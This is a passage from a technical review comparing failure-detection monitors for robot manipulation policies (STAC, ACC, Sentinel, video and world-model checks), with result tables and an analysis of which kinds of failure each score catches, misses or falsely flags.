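The extreme case is a policy that commands the same velocity in every sample at every step. Each new plan matches the old one exactly over the overlap, so STAC's distance is 0. All the sampled positions for a given future step fall into one cell, so ACE is also 0. Both scores are 0 whether the arm is moving towards the bowl or away from it. Successful rollouts normally contain some disagreement, so this policy would get a better score than most of them.

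### Erratic failures and task progression failures

Agia and colleagues divide failures into two kinds. In erratic failures, the plans conflict and the robot may hit something or knock it over. In task progression failures, the plans stay consistent but the robot stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place. The researchers argue that erratic failures need a fast alarm and that the alarm for task progression failures can come later. But a robot that turns on the wrong burner also needs to be stopped quickly, even if its plans are consistent.

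According to the 2024 paper, the two categories may not cover every failure, even though the paper defines one as all failures outside the other. The caveat makes more sense if it refers to the categories' descriptions, erratic plans and lack of progress, because some failures fit neither. For example, a robot can carry an object almost all the way to its target and then drop it.

Huang and colleagues name three ways policies fail: they hesitate at critical moments, drift off task, or commit to actions the robot cannot undo. Only hesitation suggests that the plans conflict.

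### How STAC did on each category

Agia and colleagues studied task progression failures in a second set of Close Box rollouts and in a new simulated task, Cover Object. In Cover Object, two mobile robots have about 13 seconds to spread a cloth over a box. The policy succeeded in 98% of rollouts when the box was in familiar positions and in 3% when it was elsewhere. It usually failed by releasing the cloth before reaching the box.

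| Test | STAC: TPR / TNR | Output variance: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.26 / 0.96 |
| Close Box, mainly task progression failures | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.25 / 1.00 |
| Cover Object, mainly task progression failures | 0.12 / 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.77 |

The Cover Object percentages correspond to STAC flagging 4 of 34 failures and 3 of 44 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The formula above gives these rates if about 95% of the failures had the same scores as successes and STAC caught all the others.

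The output variance did even worse, flagging 10 successes and no failures. The sampled plans therefore varied less in the failures than in many of the successes. This is strong evidence that the policy was confidently wrong, since a policy in doubt about where to release the cloth should have produced more varied plans. Presumably it had learned roughly where people or scripts release the cloth and did so there, wherever the box was. (A scripted controller produced the demonstrations for this task, so there was little variety to learn.)

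One reason STAC caught 65% of the task progression failures in Close Box may be that many of them were not steady. Agia and colleagues assigned the categories to whole test conditions, each of which they describe as leading "primarily" to one kind of failure. The six failures with familiar boxes seem to appear in both Close Box tests, because every video-based monitor has identical results on familiar boxes in the two. STAC caught all six. With unfamiliar boxes, where the policy never succeeded in this test, STAC caught 28 of 46 failures, or 61%.

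The alarm times also suggest that the task progression failures included both steady and erratic plans. With unfamiliar boxes, STAC's average alarm came after 9.1 seconds in the task progression test and after 14.7 seconds in the erratic one. If the plans in the task progression failures it caught had been steady, its running total should have grown slowly and triggered later alarms.

The tasks also differ physically. When a robot pushes a lid onto a box of the wrong size, the lid may not move as the policy predicted, and the next plan has to change. When a robot drops a cloth too early, it meets no resistance, and the cloth falls about where the policy planned to leave it. This difference would fit the hypothesis behind STAC. In Cover Object, the scene may have developed as the policy expected even though the box was in the wrong place.

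Close Box rollouts can also run longer, allowing up to 29 comparisons each, against 15 in Cover Object. But this probably matters less, because an alarm at 9.1 seconds needs only about 11 comparisons.

### Different failures and how the scores respond

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document many failures in more detail in *LIBERO-Recover*. They ran six policies on 130 simulated tasks, collected 2,178 situations in which something had gone wrong, and tested whether policies could still finish the task from there. They did not measure disagreement. In their standard setup, the robot executes all eight actions of a chunk before replanning, so consecutive chunks have no overlap for STAC or ACC to compare.

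The table shows how the two kinds of score should respond to six kinds of failure. Only the entries for jitter and for the wrong place come from tests on such failures. The others are inferences from how the scores work.

| Failure | Temporal consistency score | Sampling spread | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter between options | High | High if plans conflict at one moment, low if they all switch together | Close Box tests |
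| Repeated failed grasps | Short rises when a new attempt starts | Often low | Mostly inferred |
| Stalling | Near zero | Near zero | Inferred |
| Wrong object or place | Low | Low | Cover Object tests, for the wrong place |
| Carrying on with an empty gripper | Low | Low | Inferred |
| Slip after a sound plan | Normal before the slip, then depends on the reaction | Normal before the slip, then depends on the reaction | Inferred |

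Agia and colleagues designed STAC to detect jitter. Its detection of erratic failures in their Close Box task, where the arms hit the box or its lids, is the clearest success for any of these scores. *VLA-FAIL* reports that ACC also does well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, as in its Blocks and Kitchen tasks. Sampling spread seems less dependable for such failures, since output variance caught few of them in Close Box.

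Repeated failed grasps can look erratic even when the robot follows a steady plan in each attempt. In two of Liu and colleagues' examples, a juice carton and a moka pot had fallen over, and the robot kept reaching for them as if they were upright. The plans may agree closely during each attempt and change only when the policy starts a new attempt.

Whether a monitor catches this depends on how it combines scores. Suppose a new attempt starts every six replanning steps, and the comparison at each restart gives 1.2 while the others give 0.1. ACC's smoothing would keep the score at or below about 0.33, so a threshold of 0.7 would not trigger an alarm however long the robot kept trying. A plain running total would grow almost three times as fast as with steady plans and would eventually trigger an alarm.

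*VLA-FAIL* offers some support for this. The feature score it combines with ACC tends to do better when the robot repeats an action endlessly or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene, though the paper doesn't count these failures separately. The feature score beat ACC for both policies on only one of the six tasks, Drawer, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 against 0.83 for X-VLA and 0.69 against 0.62 for π0.5.

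When a robot stalls, every sampled plan may be to stay still, and both kinds of score should fall close to zero. *VLA-FAIL* lists confident stopping among the failures it can miss even with the feature score. Huang and colleagues also measure the size of the planned actions, but they expect trouble when actions are unusually large, and a stalled robot's are unusually small. A network trained on failures could learn to recognise both as signs of trouble, though a simple time limit may be enough to catch a stall.

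If an arm is blocked but is still being commanded to move, and the commands are velocities, the old and new plans can still agree perfectly, so STAC stays low. ACC compares positions, so it should rise if the old plan had put the gripper 5 centimetres further along by now and the new plan starts from where the gripper is stuck.

Perhaps the scores' most serious weakness is that they can miss a robot going to the wrong object or place, because its movements can be as smooth and certain as in a success. Cover Object is an example of going to the wrong place. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the robot was told to open the top drawer of a cabinet but made a placing movement near a plate. The burner failure that Rao and colleagues described, in which denoising acceleration stayed low, is similar.

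The spread should rise when some of the sampled plans go to the right object and others to the wrong one, but not when they all go to the wrong one. Giving a detector the instruction is not enough by itself to catch the second case. The detector from Huang and colleagues receives the instruction, but neither of its two action measurements includes the arm's direction of motion, so it cannot check whether the arm is heading for the object named in the instruction.

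Another robot in *LIBERO-Recover* missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged. The policy had completed the motions it planned for grasping, lifting and carrying the bowl. Unless the missing bowl changes the next plan, that plan should agree with the previous one, and the sampled plans should agree with each other.

If the policy had detected that the bowl was missing and sent the robot back for it, the plan would have changed and the temporal score would have risen, so the rise would have indicated that the robot was correcting the problem. The score is low when the robot carries on with nothing in its hand, which is worse.

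An object can slip even when the policy's plan is sound. Until the object starts to move in the gripper, the policy may behave exactly as it would in a success, so no action score can predict the slip. After that, whether the scores catch the slip depends on whether the policy reacts to it.

Liu and colleagues used a method that could help distinguish prediction from detection. They saved the simulator's state every 20 control steps (once per second) during a failed attempt to stack two bowls, then restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy could still finish the task from the first two states but not from the later ones. If researchers repeated each restart several times, they could check whether an alarm came before or after the policy became unlikely to recover. The usual tests can't show this because they give each rollout only one label.

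### Alarms when the robot is doing well

STAC can raise a false alarm when the robot correctly changes its plan in response to a disturbance. Suppose that each comparison normally gives a distance of 0.05, a successful rollout has 25 comparisons, and the alarm threshold for the running total is 3. Without a disturbance, the final total is 1.25. If someone moves the block and every plan switches to the other side, that one comparison can give a distance of 2, which raises the final total to 3.2 and triggers the alarm.

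A policy that recovers from its own mistakes can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues started π0 from states in which an action had failed but the scene was almost unchanged, such as after a missed grasp. The policy finished the task in 39% to 56% of these rollouts, depending on the group of tasks. If a monitor raised an alarm at every such retry, roughly half of its alarms would be false.

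For harder recoveries, the better response can require an even larger change of plan. In one case, a bowl stood between the robot and the wine bottle it had to pick up. The robot should have moved the bowl first, but it reached straight for the bottle and hit the bowl again. A temporal score would probably have been higher if the robot had moved the bowl. In states where another object was in the way like this, π0 finished the task in at most 8% of rollouts, so an alarm in those states would usually be correct whatever the score measured.

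Smoothing makes ACC less likely to flag a single change of plan, but it also hides the occasional changes in a loop of failed grasps. Making the monitor more tolerant of successful recoveries may therefore make it miss more failed ones. Adding successful recoveries to the calibration set has a similar effect because it raises the threshold.

The scores can also rise when the policy has an ordinary choice between two good routes. Sampling spread can increase before the policy chooses, and STAC's distance can increase when it commits to a route. It is unclear how often disturbances cause false alarms, because most of the tests changed the scene before the rollout began.

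### Checking progress and outcomes

A monitor can catch a steady failure only if it has information about what the robot has achieved. Agia and colleagues get this information from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They give it a description of the task, about one image per second from the rollout so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and ask whether the robot is still on course to complete the task. Their combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either this video monitor or STAC does.

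| Test | Video monitor: TPR / TNR | Sentinel: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 0.77 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Close Box, mainly task progression failures | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Cover Object | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Push Chair (real) | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

In Cover Object, Sentinel caught 88% of failures, compared with 12% for STAC alone, and raised false alarms in 11% of successes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the video monitor, which caught 29 of the 34 failures by itself, while STAC added one more. Combining the two helped more with the erratic Close Box failures, where the video monitor missed 23% and STAC caught almost all of them.

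Sentinel raises an alarm when either monitor does, so it can catch a failure that one score misses, which is impossible under a rule that requires both alarms, like FIPER's. The drawback is that the two monitors' false alarm rates can add up. *VLA-FAIL* uses the same kind of rule as Sentinel, and on Kitchen with π0.5, combining ACC with the weaker feature score reduced the area from 0.99 for ACC alone to 0.74. The feature score alone had an area of 0.62.

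The video monitor's results also depended heavily on which model it used. In Cover Object, GPT-4o flagged 95% of successes as failures, so Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took a majority vote over three prompts. In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, longer than a whole Cover Object rollout. The paper reports that with unfamiliar box positions, adding STAC moved the average alarm from 12.0 to 8.7 seconds, but STAC flagged only three of the failures in that setting, too few to change the average that much.

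World-action models allow a different check because these policies predict future camera images as well as actions. A monitor can compare the predicted scene with the one the camera records after the robot acts. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) tested this with two such policies in *Is the Future Compatible?*. Agreement between the predicted and recorded scenes separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 for one policy and 0.88 for the other.

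Those figures are somewhat optimistic because they exclude tasks on which average agreement was higher in failures than in successes. Across all tasks, average agreement was higher in successes than in failures by 0.76 standard deviations for one policy and 0.99 for the other. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.76.

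This check should help when the gripper is empty, since a policy that predicts a bowl in the gripper will be wrong about the next image. It should help less when a policy goes to the wrong object, because the robot may do exactly what the policy predicted. Stalling also remains a problem. Ruan and colleagues found that some failed rollouts had unusually high agreement because almost nothing in the scene was moving, which made the next image easy to predict. For this reason, failures scored higher than successes on some tasks, including turning on a sink tap. The amount of change between images dropped sharply in these failures, so a monitor could measure it separately and treat high agreement in a motionless scene as weak evidence that the task is going well.
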